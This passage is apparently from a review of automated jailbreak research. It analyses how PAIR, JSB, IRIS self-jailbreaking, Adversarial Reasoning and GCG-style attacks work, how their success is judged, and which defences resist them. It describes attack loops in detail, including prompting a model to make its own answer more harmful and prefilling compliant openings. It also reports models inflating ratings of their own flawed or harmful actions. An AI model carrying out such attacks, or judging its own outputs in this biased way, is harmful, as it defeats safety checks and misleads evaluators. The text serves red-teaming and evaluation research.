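If Franco had reported the in-loop verdicts, Opus 4.8 would have appeared to fail on about half the attempts. The in-loop judge's precision may be somewhat better than the third column suggests, because the panel was strict. Across all attacks, one of its members confirmed only 20% of the responses it reviewed. Even so, most of the in-loop successes were ones that several judges wouldn't accept.

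The panel's rates are also lower bounds because they leave out successes that the in-loop judge missed, and any that PAIR might have found if a false positive hadn't stopped it early.

Nguyen and colleagues scored one set of PAIR runs in three ways, with 50 requests per target and up to nine responses per request.

| Target | Refusal matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3-30B with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
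| Llama-2-7B | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 44% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 34% | 20% |

On Llama-2, the same attack could count as a near-total success or a near-total failure, and there were no independent human labels to show which was right. Qwen3-30B had also been the judge during the attack, so even the lowest figures could include mistakes it made then and repeated when scoring the results.

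### Engagement times specificity

Many disputed responses neither refuse nor help much. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built an attack around a score meant to identify these responses. The score comes from Jev, a judge model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing a verdict.

Jev sorts the target's response into one of seven categories: refusal, refusal with a safe alternative, harmless answer to a different question, compliance, a mixture of refusal and compliance, repetition of the request, or unclear. The probability of engagement is the sum of the probabilities for compliance and for the mixture. Jev also rates how specific the response is on a scale from 0, for nothing that serves the request, to 3, for detailed steps that someone could follow. Dividing by three gives a specificity between 0 and 1. The score is then

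$$m=P_{\text{engage}}\times S$$

Suppose Jev assigns a 90% probability that the target tried to do what was asked, but gives the answer a specificity of only 0.2. The score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. In the onion soup example, "cook some onions and add liquid" would be such an answer. A phrase list would count it as a success because it contains no refusal, but Tan and colleagues' attack stops only at a score of 0.7. A specificity rating of 2 out of 3, which means concrete details with major gaps, is too low to reach 0.7 even when the probability is 100%.

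The score avoids several of refusal matching's errors. For example, a response that apologizes and then helps can still score highly, and one that agrees but has no content can't. But neither factor measures whether the answer is correct, so detailed instructions could score as well as working ones even if they fail.

A product also doesn't show which factor was low. An engagement of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.9 would give 0.18 as well. Tan and colleagues therefore add a sentence naming the main weakness, such as a refusal or a lack of detail, when they give the attacker the score. They also convert the score to PAIR's scale of 1 to 10, where 0.18 becomes 3.

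One of their defence tests gives some idea of how often the score misses a real success. They blocked responses that scored 0.5 or more, which reduced PAIR's success rate on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B from 57% to 3%. The score therefore caught 54 of the 57 responses that another judge counted as successes. The test doesn't give a false positive rate, because it is unknown how many failed attempts the score would also have flagged.

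### PAIR on 2026 models

Tan and colleagues compared their attack, JSB, with PAIR on three small hosted models and five open-weight ones. Mixtral was the attacker throughout, and PAIR used GPT-4o-mini as its in-loop judge. For each request, each attack could submit one response from its first ten queries. Two evaluators not used in the search then scored that response. HarmBench's classifier gives a yes or no, and StrongREJECT's rates how useful the response is for the harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1. The results below are for 100 requests from AdvBench, a common test set.

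| Target | PAIR, HarmBench | JSB, HarmBench | PAIR, StrongREJECT | JSB, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 19% | 0.222 | 0.364 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 66% | 0.523 | 0.686 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 78% | 0.597 | 0.781 |
| Five open-weight models, average | 59% | 84% | 0.716 | 0.833 |

The HarmBench columns are success rates and the StrongREJECT columns are average ratings, so they aren't directly comparable. JSB scores higher on both for every target, so its advantage is unlikely to come from one evaluator's quirks. The two evaluators differ more on individual responses. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even if all 22 of PAIR's successes had received a perfect StrongREJECT rating, the other 78 responses would have to average about 0.39 to produce the overall score. StrongREJECT evidently gave a lot of partial credit to responses HarmBench counted as failures.

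The choice of evaluator can also change which attack ranks higher. According to HarmBench, TAP, a related attack that explores several revisions at once, succeeded on 15% of requests against Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with 2% for PAIR. But PAIR had a slightly higher average StrongREJECT score, at 0.222 compared with 0.207 for TAP.

These PAIR figures aren't comparable with the early ones, because the budget was 10 queries instead of 90 and the requests and evaluators were different. Tan and colleagues kept PAIR's 30 parallel streams. If the streams advanced together, all 10 queries were opening attempts, and the results measure PAIR without feedback.

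Comparing JSB with PAIR doesn't isolate the effect of richer feedback, because the two also differ in their in-loop judge, opening instructions, number of streams, way of choosing the next revision and stopping rule. Tan and colleagues tested other stopping thresholds and another attacker model, but they didn't run JSB without the diagnostic sentence or give PAIR the new score.

The threshold test shows that an in-loop judge's mistakes can lower an attack's success rate. With a larger query budget on the open-weight models, stopping at a score of 0.5 gave a HarmBench success rate of 83.2%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increased the success rate to 90.6% and the average number of queries from 6.7 to 13. Some responses that passed the lower threshold were evidently failures, and further searching would have found better ones.

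JSB's results with even fewer queries suggest that much of its advantage doesn't come from feedback. With a budget of five, it beat the best competing attack by 12 to 14 percentage points on three of the open-weight models. JSB runs six streams, so if they advance together, all five queries were opening prompts, sent before any feedback. Its lead must then have come from better opening prompts or from Jev's choice of which of the five responses to submit. A better in-loop judge can raise an attack's success rate by choosing a better response to submit, even if the attacker model never reads its feedback.

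## IRIS: a model that explains its refusals and rates its own answers

IRIS (Iterative Refinement Induced Self-Jailbreak) uses the same model as attacker and target, whereas PAIR uses one model to attack another. The model explains its own refusals, revises the prompts and rates its own answers. Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024) reported in *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* that IRIS succeeded against GPT-4 on 98% of 50 harmful requests, averaging fewer than seven queries per request.

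The attack has a refinement stage and a rating stage. During refinement, the program sends the harmful request to the target model. If the model refuses, the program asks it to explain why the attempt failed and to revise the prompt, then sends it the revised version. The program allows up to four rounds, but one or two were enough more than 80% of the time.

Once a response no longer counts as a refusal, the program asks the model, in a single query, to rate the response's harmfulness from 1 to 5 and make it more harmful. Ramesh and colleagues added this stage because a response that gets through refinement may be long but harmless. The stage runs once, and its output is the attack's final answer.

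The only automated test in IRIS is a word count. The model's explanation and rating don't decide whether the attack has worked, since the explanation is free text and the program doesn't compare the rating with any threshold.

### Refusal by length

IRIS counts a response as a refusal if it has fewer than 20 words. This rule ignores wording, so it avoids the phrase list's problems with apologies and words like "creativity". However, it misclassifies short answers, such as a one-line recipe, as refusals and longer refusals as answers.

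Ramesh and colleagues scored the responses produced by refinement alone, with two trials per request, and found jailbreaks on 68% of requests for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4 Turbo. With the rating stage included, two trials succeeded on 100% and 98% of requests. A request can only reach the rating stage if a response passes the length rule. If both sets of figures come from the same runs, a response that wasn't a jailbreak must have passed the rule on at least 32% of requests for GPT-4 and 44% for GPT-4 Turbo.

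These mistakes ended refinement early and left the remaining work to the rating stage. They didn't directly inflate the reported success rate, because a person judged the final output.

The rule probably suits newer models less well. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified the refusals of 16 models by the reasons given. GPT-4o, from 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, but across all the models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 39% included substantive help with something safer. Li and colleagues don't give word counts, but a refusal with a reason and an alternative will often exceed 20 words. The refusals that Helm and colleagues collected were, on average, long enough to pass.

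Li and colleagues also found that more than 90% of refusals from early 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic models included an apology, compared with 0 to 4% for models from early 2026. This change also makes phrase lists less reliable, since many of their entries are apologies.

### The 2024 results

The 50 requests came from a subset of AdvBench that Chao and colleagues compiled for PAIR. In each row below, the same model was both attacker and target.

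| Model | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92% | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94% | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 4.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 44% | 5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 4.3 |

One human annotator decided which final outputs were jailbreaks, meaning that they answered the original request with relevant harmful content. This kept the final evaluator separate from the model that ran the attack. The annotator had agreed with the researchers on all 30 examples in a training exercise, but that result is still compatible with a disagreement rate of nearly 10%. The number of requests was also small, so the attack's 46 successes out of 50 with GPT-4 Turbo are compatible with an underlying rate of about 81% to 97%. On the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, the rate was similar, at 96%.

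Ramesh and colleagues compared IRIS with PAIR and TAP. PAIR had succeeded on 44% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo and 60% against GPT-4, while TAP had succeeded on 76% and 74%. Ramesh and colleagues took these figures from a 2023 paper, so the GPT-4 Turbo results must be for an older version than the April 2024 one that IRIS attacked.

The attack's low success rate on Llama-3-8B may reflect how poorly the model carried out the attack rather than how well it resisted, since the same model was both attacker and target. Ramesh and colleagues favour this explanation because success rose with the models' ability to follow the attack's instructions.

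Anthropic's Claude 3 models resisted the refinement stage, so IRIS couldn't use them as both attacker and target. When Ramesh and colleagues instead gave them prompts refined by GPT-4 Turbo, then ran the rating stage on the responses, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests for Claude 3 Opus and 92% for Claude 3 Sonnet. The success rate of a self-attack therefore depends on whether the model will carry out the attacker's role, as well as on how robust it is as a target.

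All these figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the strongest family of attacks succeeded on about 5% to 9% of attempts against three recent models. However, that study used different attacks, and its rates are per attempt rather than per request.

### A rating that changes what it rates

To find out what the rating stage contributes, Ramesh and colleagues ran it on texts that hadn't come from a jailbreak: a safe answer to the request, an irrelevant text and a fixed one-line refusal. The table shows the share of requests that still ended in a jailbreak.

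| Model | Response from refinement | Safe answer | Irrelevant text | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 50% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 92% | 80% | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 86% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92% | 84% | 82% | 60% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the Claude models, the first column again relies on prompts that GPT-4 Turbo refined. (The paper's prose names irrelevant text as the exception to the April GPT-4 Turbo's high rates, but in its table the exception is the refusal.)

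When the rating stage started from a one-line refusal, which contains nothing harmful to build on, GPT-4 still produced a harmful answer on 58% of requests. The harmful content must have come from the rating stage itself. This stage can therefore jailbreak some models on its own, and it may account for most of the apparent success of refinement. Claude 3 Opus never produced a jailbreak from the three substitute texts, so the attack on that model depended on the response from refinement.

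The two versions of GPT-4 Turbo came out less than three months apart. The success rate from a safe answer was 14% on one and 80% on the other, so a result for "GPT-4 Turbo" means little without the version.

The ablation also shows why the 1-to-5 score can't measure the attack's result. The model rates the old text and then replaces it. It may give the old text a 3 and then try to write something that deserves a 5, but only the human annotator rates the new text. Ramesh and colleagues don't report the model's ratings or compare them with the annotator's verdicts, so their experiment provides no evidence about whether GPT-4 could rate its own answers accurately. Testing that would require asking GPT-4 to rate its answers without rewriting them, then comparing its ratings with human labels for the same text.

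### A true cause or a useful story

The self-explanation could help the attack without being true. Ramesh and colleagues consider it vital for well-aligned models because these tend to refuse when asked directly to revise a failed prompt. If so, the explanation works by making the model less likely to refuse the revision request, whether or not it identifies the real cause of the original refusal. They didn't run IRIS without the explanation, or with one written by another model, so its contribution is unknown. Removing the similar self-comment from PAIR made little difference.

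The paper's best evidence for an effect specific to self-attack is that prompts refined on one model work less well on another. Prompts refined on GPT-4 succeeded on 98% of requests there but 78% on GPT-4 Turbo, and those refined on GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 92% there but 76% on GPT-4. However, the loop kept revising each prompt until the model it was refined on stopped refusing, so the prompts should do better on that model even if the explanations were worthless.

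More recent research has tested self-explanations directly. The most informative study is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Their idea is that if an explanation describes how a model really decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each answer with an explanation. Five other models then predicted the answer to a slightly altered question, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

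$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here A is the accuracy of the predictions, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation removes 10 of the 30 points of error, which gives an NSG of 33%.

Over 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. But much of this came from the explanation being sensible rather than from the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer:

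| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

An outsider's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The remaining gap is small but consistent, which suggests that models have some access to their own reasons that outsiders lack.

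Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

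None of these questions involved refusals. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, with an NSG of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes diagnosis. Deciding whether to refuse a harmful request is probably more like judging a moral dilemma, so 11% to 37% may be too high for an attack like IRIS.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models can predict their refusals, rather than explain them. Four models predicted whether they would refuse a request, then responded to it in a new conversation. Their accuracy ranged from 80% for Llama 3.1 405B to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy was 56% to 79%. This is not much better than guessing, because each request had three phrasings, and always choosing the more common outcome for a mixed request would be right about 67% of the time. Models seem to be worst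 at predicting their refusals on these borderline requests, which jailbreaks depend on.

An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also provides direct evidence that models can invent reasons. Researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's response, and the model normally dismissed the word as an accident. When they also planted a representation of the word in the model's earlier internal activity, the model claimed to have meant the word and made up an explanation for it.

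The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own states as mixed. A model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own token probabilities no better than those of other models.

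The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical and argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect introspection. It also says that asking for an explanation may change the model's decision, which would make the explanation useless as a measurement but wouldn't matter to an attacker. It seems most likely that the explanations in IRIS were largely plausible accounts that another model could have written, and that they helped by changing what the model did next.

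### How accurate are self-ratings?

A model's rating of its own work depends heavily on the context in which it sees that work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions, either in a fresh conversation or right after producing them. The models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output.

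For code, the researchers could run tests to see which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working patch outscored a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. When GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same response, this fell to 89%, mostly because it inflated the ratings of broken patches. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 99% when rating the same patches in the same format, so the format alone didn't cause the drop.

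Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect on its ratings. The ratings changed when the text appeared in the model's side of the conversation, which is easy to avoid by asking for the rating in a fresh conversation.

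If a model rates its own answers too favorably, the effect on measured jailbreak success would depend on what it is asked to rate. When rating harmfulness, it would score its answers as safer than they are, making an attack look less successful. The same bias would produce false positives if the model were rating how well an answer fulfilled the request.

A fresh conversation doesn't remove every bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often judges passed work that a program had marked as failed. They divided each judge's false positive rate on its own work by its rate on the work of unrelated models. On coding problems the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, at 97%, so its false positive rate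 on other models' work was probably low to begin with, and its rare failed solutions may be harder to spot than other models'.

Most judges showed no statistically clear bias on simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. That makes sense if self-preference comes partly from a model repeating its own mistakes, because checking for commas is much easier than checking a program. Checking whether a jailbreak response contains working instructions is much more like checking a program.

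*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found self-preference in newer models as well. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the models' names reduced the gap slightly. The physicians' review isn't finished, so a model may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the others were wrong.

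Ansari and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 positions higher than other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale of 0 to 5. A strict judge can score its own answers low and still prefer them to other models' answers. Raw self-ratings from different models therefore aren't comparable, and a 4 from one model may indicate a worse answer than a 3 from another.

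### Self-assessment as a defence

Despite these errors, models can often recognise harmful content that they have been tricked into producing. In *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), researchers undid models' safety training. Depending on how they did this, some models still rated harmful requests as harmful while complying with them, and others lost that judgement along with their refusals. A defence can use the judgement in models that retain it.

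The simplest version asks a model whether its finished answer is harmful and withholds the answer if so. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) reports that an earlier defence of this kind cut attack success to almost zero without extra training. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) proposes running the check at regular intervals as the model writes, so that it can stop partway through.

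Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, trained the model itself to check its intended answer. It first drafts a summary of the answer where the user can't see it, compares the summary with safety policies, and then answers or refuses. They had it check the answer because a disguised request may look innocent even when the answer to it clearly isn't.

The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B's responses that Llama Guard classified as safe. The average covers seven sets of jailbreak prompts and the plain requests.

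| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average | Against PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 26% |
| Fine-tuned on jailbreak examples, no self-check | 72% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned with the self-check | 90% | 70% |
| Self-check plus reinforcement learning | 99% | 97% |

The model in the last row also scored well on evaluators other than Llama Guard. This matters because the reinforcement learning rewarded it for satisfying Llama Guard, so it could have learned to satisfy only that classifier. HarmBench's classifier, which had no part in the training, labelled 99.6% of the model's responses safe, and its average score from StrongREJECT's evaluator was 0.98 out of 1. Its accuracy in answering harmless requests that look suspicious rose from 93% to 97%, so it didn't achieve these scores by refusing everything. Its average on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 62% to 58%.

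Cao and colleagues argue that prompting a model to be careful isn't enough, because the model lacks enough knowledge of the safety policies to check its answers reliably. A safety prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's rate of safe responses on two of the attacks from 35% to 80%, but the model also refused more harmless requests. The fine-tuned 8B model gave safe responses to the same attacks 93% of the time.

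Self-assessment can be less precise in this defence than in a reported success rate. The self-check only has to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, and an occasional needless refusal is tolerable. It doesn't have to determine whether harmful instructions would work, or whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 5. Cao and colleagues also used outside evaluators to measure how well the self-check worked, which was not done for IRIS's ratings.

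## Adversarial Reasoning: how probable the target finds a wanted answer

PAIR's attacker model gets little feedback when the target gives every prompt the same short refusal. An attack with access to token probabilities can instead track the probability the target assigns to a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for onion soup:", after each prompt.

### The loss on a compliant opening

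For a prompt x and an opening y of N tokens, the measure is the average negative log-probability:

$$\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

This is the logarithm of the opening's perplexity. Researchers call it the loss, because the search tries to lower it.

Suppose the opening has ten tokens and the target refuses two different prompts. After the first prompt, the opening has a loss of 3, a perplexity of about 20, and a total probability of about one in ten trillion. After the second, it has a loss of 2, a perplexity of about 7.4, and a total probability of about one in 500 million. The target will practically always refuse both prompts, but the opening is about 22,000 times more likely after the second.

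The signal comes from GCG. Zou and colleagues add up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, but this ranks prompts for the same request in the same order. Their wanted text is an opening that repeats the request, because they expected a model that starts this way to usually go on to answer. They rejected a complete harmful answer because the target could comply in many other wordings and the resulting suffix would suit only one request. They also rejected a single token, such as "Sure", because a prompt that changed the subject and asked for a joke would make it likely too.

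The loss tracks success well when the wanted text is the whole goal. In GCG's exact-string test on Llama-2-7B, four search methods ended with average losses of 0.3, 0.9, 4.5 and 5.0, and got the model to produce 57%, 3%, 0% and 0% of the strings, respectively. With ordinary requests, the loss tracks success less closely because it covers only the start of the answer. It tracks success even less closely on models that weren't used in the search. When Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on such models, success rose while the loss was falling quickly, then declined as the search continued.

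*Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports that published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B range from 23.7% to 88%, and that newer models are probably more robust. The range is wide partly because the tests differ. Zou and colleagues got 88% with a single suffix optimised on 25 requests together, and 56% when they ran a separate search for each request.

Calculating the loss requires the probability of every token in the opening, including tokens that the target would rarely choose. GCG also needs gradients. Hosted services often return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, or none. An attacker may be unable to calculate the loss even for an open-weight model if it is too large for their hardware and the company hosting it doesn't return full probabilities.

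### From a ranking to advice

GCG uses the loss to choose tokens, and its suffixes are mostly gibberish. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, used the same loss to guide an attacker model that writes ordinary language. Their attack needs the target's probabilities but not its gradients. For one harmful request, it goes like this:

1. The attacker model reads a set of instructions and writes 16 prompts.
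2. The program calculates the loss for each prompt and sorts the prompts from lowest to highest.
3. A feedback model reads some of the sorted prompts and explains in words why the better ones might be better. It does this eight times, with different selections.
4. A refiner model uses each explanation to rewrite the instructions, which gives eight new versions.
5. The program scores each version by the lowest loss among the prompts it produces. It keeps up to 32 versions and continues from the best one, which may be an older version if the new ones are worse.

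The feedback model receives the prompts ranked by loss, but not the losses themselves, because weaker models had trouble sorting prompts by the numbers. Over 15 iterations, the target answers up to 240 prompts, and the program makes more than 1,700 further loss calculations. HarmBench's judge scores the responses, and the team checked every apparent jailbreak by hand, so a low loss alone never counts as a success.

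The table shows success rates on 50 HarmBench requests. Mixtral was the attacker model for the last three attacks.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Adversarial Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32% | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 6% | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

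Circuit breakers are a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. R2D2 is a model trained to resist attacks like GCG. GCG nearly always failed against both, while Adversarial Reasoning often succeeded using the same loss, so the loss alone can't explain GCG's failures. PAIR also did far better than GCG without using the loss, which suggests that much of the advantage over GCG came from readable prompts.

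Adversarial Reasoning differs from PAIR not only in its graded signal but also in having a separate feedback model, a different search and the ability to return to earlier versions, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the value of the signal either. Adversarial Reasoning seems to depend less on a capable attacker model. With the weaker Vicuna-13B as the attacker, it still succeeded on 64% of requests against Llama-3-8B, while PAIR fell to 20%.

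### Does a lower loss mean a better prompt?

Sabbaghi and colleagues ran several tests of the signal. In the first, the lowest loss fell until about the tenth iteration and then fluctuated slightly. The loop can lower the loss, though any search that tries many prompts and keeps the best would produce some of this fall. The test doesn't show whether the lower loss led to more jailbreaks.

On average, successful attempts both started and ended with a lower loss than failed ones. The difference at the start is a problem for the signal because it existed before any feedback. Some requests are easier than others, and an easy request could have both a low loss and a high chance of success. Length may also have contributed. The opening repeats the request, so if the plotted loss is the sum in the paper's formula rather than an average, longer requests would tend to have higher losses. A better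 test would check whether, among prompts for the same request, those with a lower loss succeeded more often.

The loss is also unsuitable as a stopping rule. On Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, the loss stayed well above its level on the undefended model, yet the attack succeeded on 44% of requests. The successful responses didn't begin with the wanted opening, and the target sometimes refused first and then complied. An attacker who waited for the opening to become probable would have missed these successes.

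In the most direct test, Sabbaghi and colleagues reversed or shuffled the order in which the feedback model received the prompts. They reran the attack on ten requests where it had succeeded after at least one round of feedback.

| Order given to the feedback model | Successes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 10 of 10 |
| Reversed | 5 of 10 |
| Shuffled | 4 of 10 |

The drop suggests that the correct ranking helps, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because the team selected requests that had succeeded, which made the first row 10 out of 10. The attack involves chance, so a second run in the correct order would probably have failed on some of them. The difference between 4 and 5 is meaningless with ten requests, but it is odd that the reversed order did no worse than the shuffled one, since it should have pushed the search in the wrong direction. Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that the feedback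 model partly follows whichever prompt comes last.

The wrong order affected only the verbal advice. The program still used the true losses to decide which instructions to keep, so the remaining successes could have come from that selection or from repeated attempts. This experiment therefore can't measure how much the loss contributes overall.

The experiments with PAIR left open whether feedback helps at all, and the timing of Adversarial Reasoning's successes bears on that question. On Llama-2-7B, 37% of its successes came after the third iteration, compared with 11% for PAIR when extended to 15 iterations. On the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B, 57% of Adversarial Reasoning's successes came that late. Late successes would be expected if feedback were improving the prompts. However, each iteration also sends 16 more prompts, and repetition alone would produce some late successes.

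When the target was a closed model, Sabbaghi and colleagues calculated the loss on open models and sent the resulting prompts to the target. The first two columns below give the range over three open models, each used alone. The last column gives the results from using the average of their losses.

| Target | Only the best prompt | Every prompt | Every prompt, average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2–4% | 10–18% | 36% |
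| GPT-4o | 28–42% | 78–94% | 86% |
| o1-preview | 10–14% | 6–30% | 56% |

These targets are long out of date, but the gap between the first two columns is still useful. The best prompt was the one that jailbroke the open model or had the lowest loss on it. Sending the other prompts as well raised the success rate a lot in most cases, so the loss on one model is a poor guide to which prompt will work on another. Some of that increase would be expected anyway, because up to 240 prompts have more chances to succeed than one.

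### When the opening is probable but the answer is harmless

The likelihood signal relies on the assumption that a compliant opening leads to a compliant answer. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos et al., 2024) tested this by running GCG on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelling 800 responses by hand. An answer counted as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic.

About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, but Gemma-2 rarely did. It usually began with the wanted opening, then gave an incomplete answer or one that didn't really fulfill the request. When Zhu and colleagues sorted the attacks by final loss, those with a lower loss had fewer refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%.

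A poor search might explain those failures, so the team also wrote the opening into the target's response and let the target continue. This technique, called prefilling, guarantees the opening that the search tries to elicit. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than before.

These results are consistent with those of Sabbaghi and colleagues if the loss mainly predicts whether the target will refuse at once. The loss would then help against a target like Llama-2, which refused immediately, but be of little use against one like Gemma-2, which agreed first and backed out later. Zhu and colleagues found that newer models were less likely to refuse directly.

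The fixed wording can also be unnatural for the target model. Llama-3 often begins an answer with "Here" but rarely with "Sure", so a search for "Sure, here" wastes effort on a phrase the model is unlikely to use. Shortening it to "Here" produced both lower losses and more successes. Zhu and colleagues chose openings for each model, preferring those that were already fairly probable and that led to full answers when prefilled. This raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 16% to 70%, according to their own judge model. The likelihood signal can therefore be much more useful when the attacker chooses the opening well.

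Even then, the opening's probability doesn't measure all of a prompt's effects. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that many GCG suffixes raise the success rate of prefilling attacks. Those attacks already supply the opening, so the suffixes must also affect what comes after it.

### Rewarding any harmful answer

In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) argue that the objective is "inconsistent", meaning that improving it doesn't necessarily make the attack stronger. In one example, GCG raised the probability of the wanted opening on Gemma 1.1 7B above 60%, but the target still completed the answer harmlessly, so even a search that fully maximizes the objective could fail. The objective can also fail to register a successful attack, because it gives no credit to a harmful answer that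 begins differently.

They proposed maximising the expected score from a judge over all the responses the target might give:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

Here R is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely response y is to be harmful. If those estimates are accurate probabilities, the expression equals the chance that prompt x produces a harmful response. For example, if a prompt leads to a harmful answer half the time and a refusal otherwise, the expression equals 0.5 under an ideal judge, regardless of how the answers begin.

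No program can check every possible response, so the attack uses up to four: the wanted opening with a continuation, the target's likeliest response, a random response, and a harmful response from earlier in the search, if there is one. It compares each response's score with the average of the others, then looks for prompts that make the higher-scoring responses more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. If the only response is the wanted opening, with a fixed score of 1, the attack's objective reduces to GCG's.

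Geisler and colleagues tried both objectives with GCG and with PGD, another attack that uses gradients, on 200 HarmBench requests.

| Target | GCG, wanted opening | GCG, judge's score | PGD, wanted opening | PGD, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
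| Vicuna-7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The GCG gains may be inflated because the same HarmBench judge guided the new version and scored its results. The PGD runs are a better test because a smaller HarmBench judge guided the search and the main one scored the results.

In those runs, the in-loop judge counted 96% of the attacks on Gemma 1.1 2B as successes, while the final judge counted 70% when it read responses of the same length. On Llama-3-8B, the final judge gave the new objective a lower success rate than the old one on these short responses (48% vs. 55%). The new objective did better on every target only with responses of up to 512 tokens, as in the table. The evidence for the new objective is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the two judges may share some errors because they come from the same benchmark.

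The paper's abstract reports that attack success against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers rose from 2% to 50%. The 50% covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and the search started from those successful answers. On the full set, the new objective scored 23% with the standard opening. Openings chosen by Zhu and colleagues' method raised the old objective to 14% and the new one to 48%. A researcher who had tried only the standard version of GCG would have greatly overestimated this defence.

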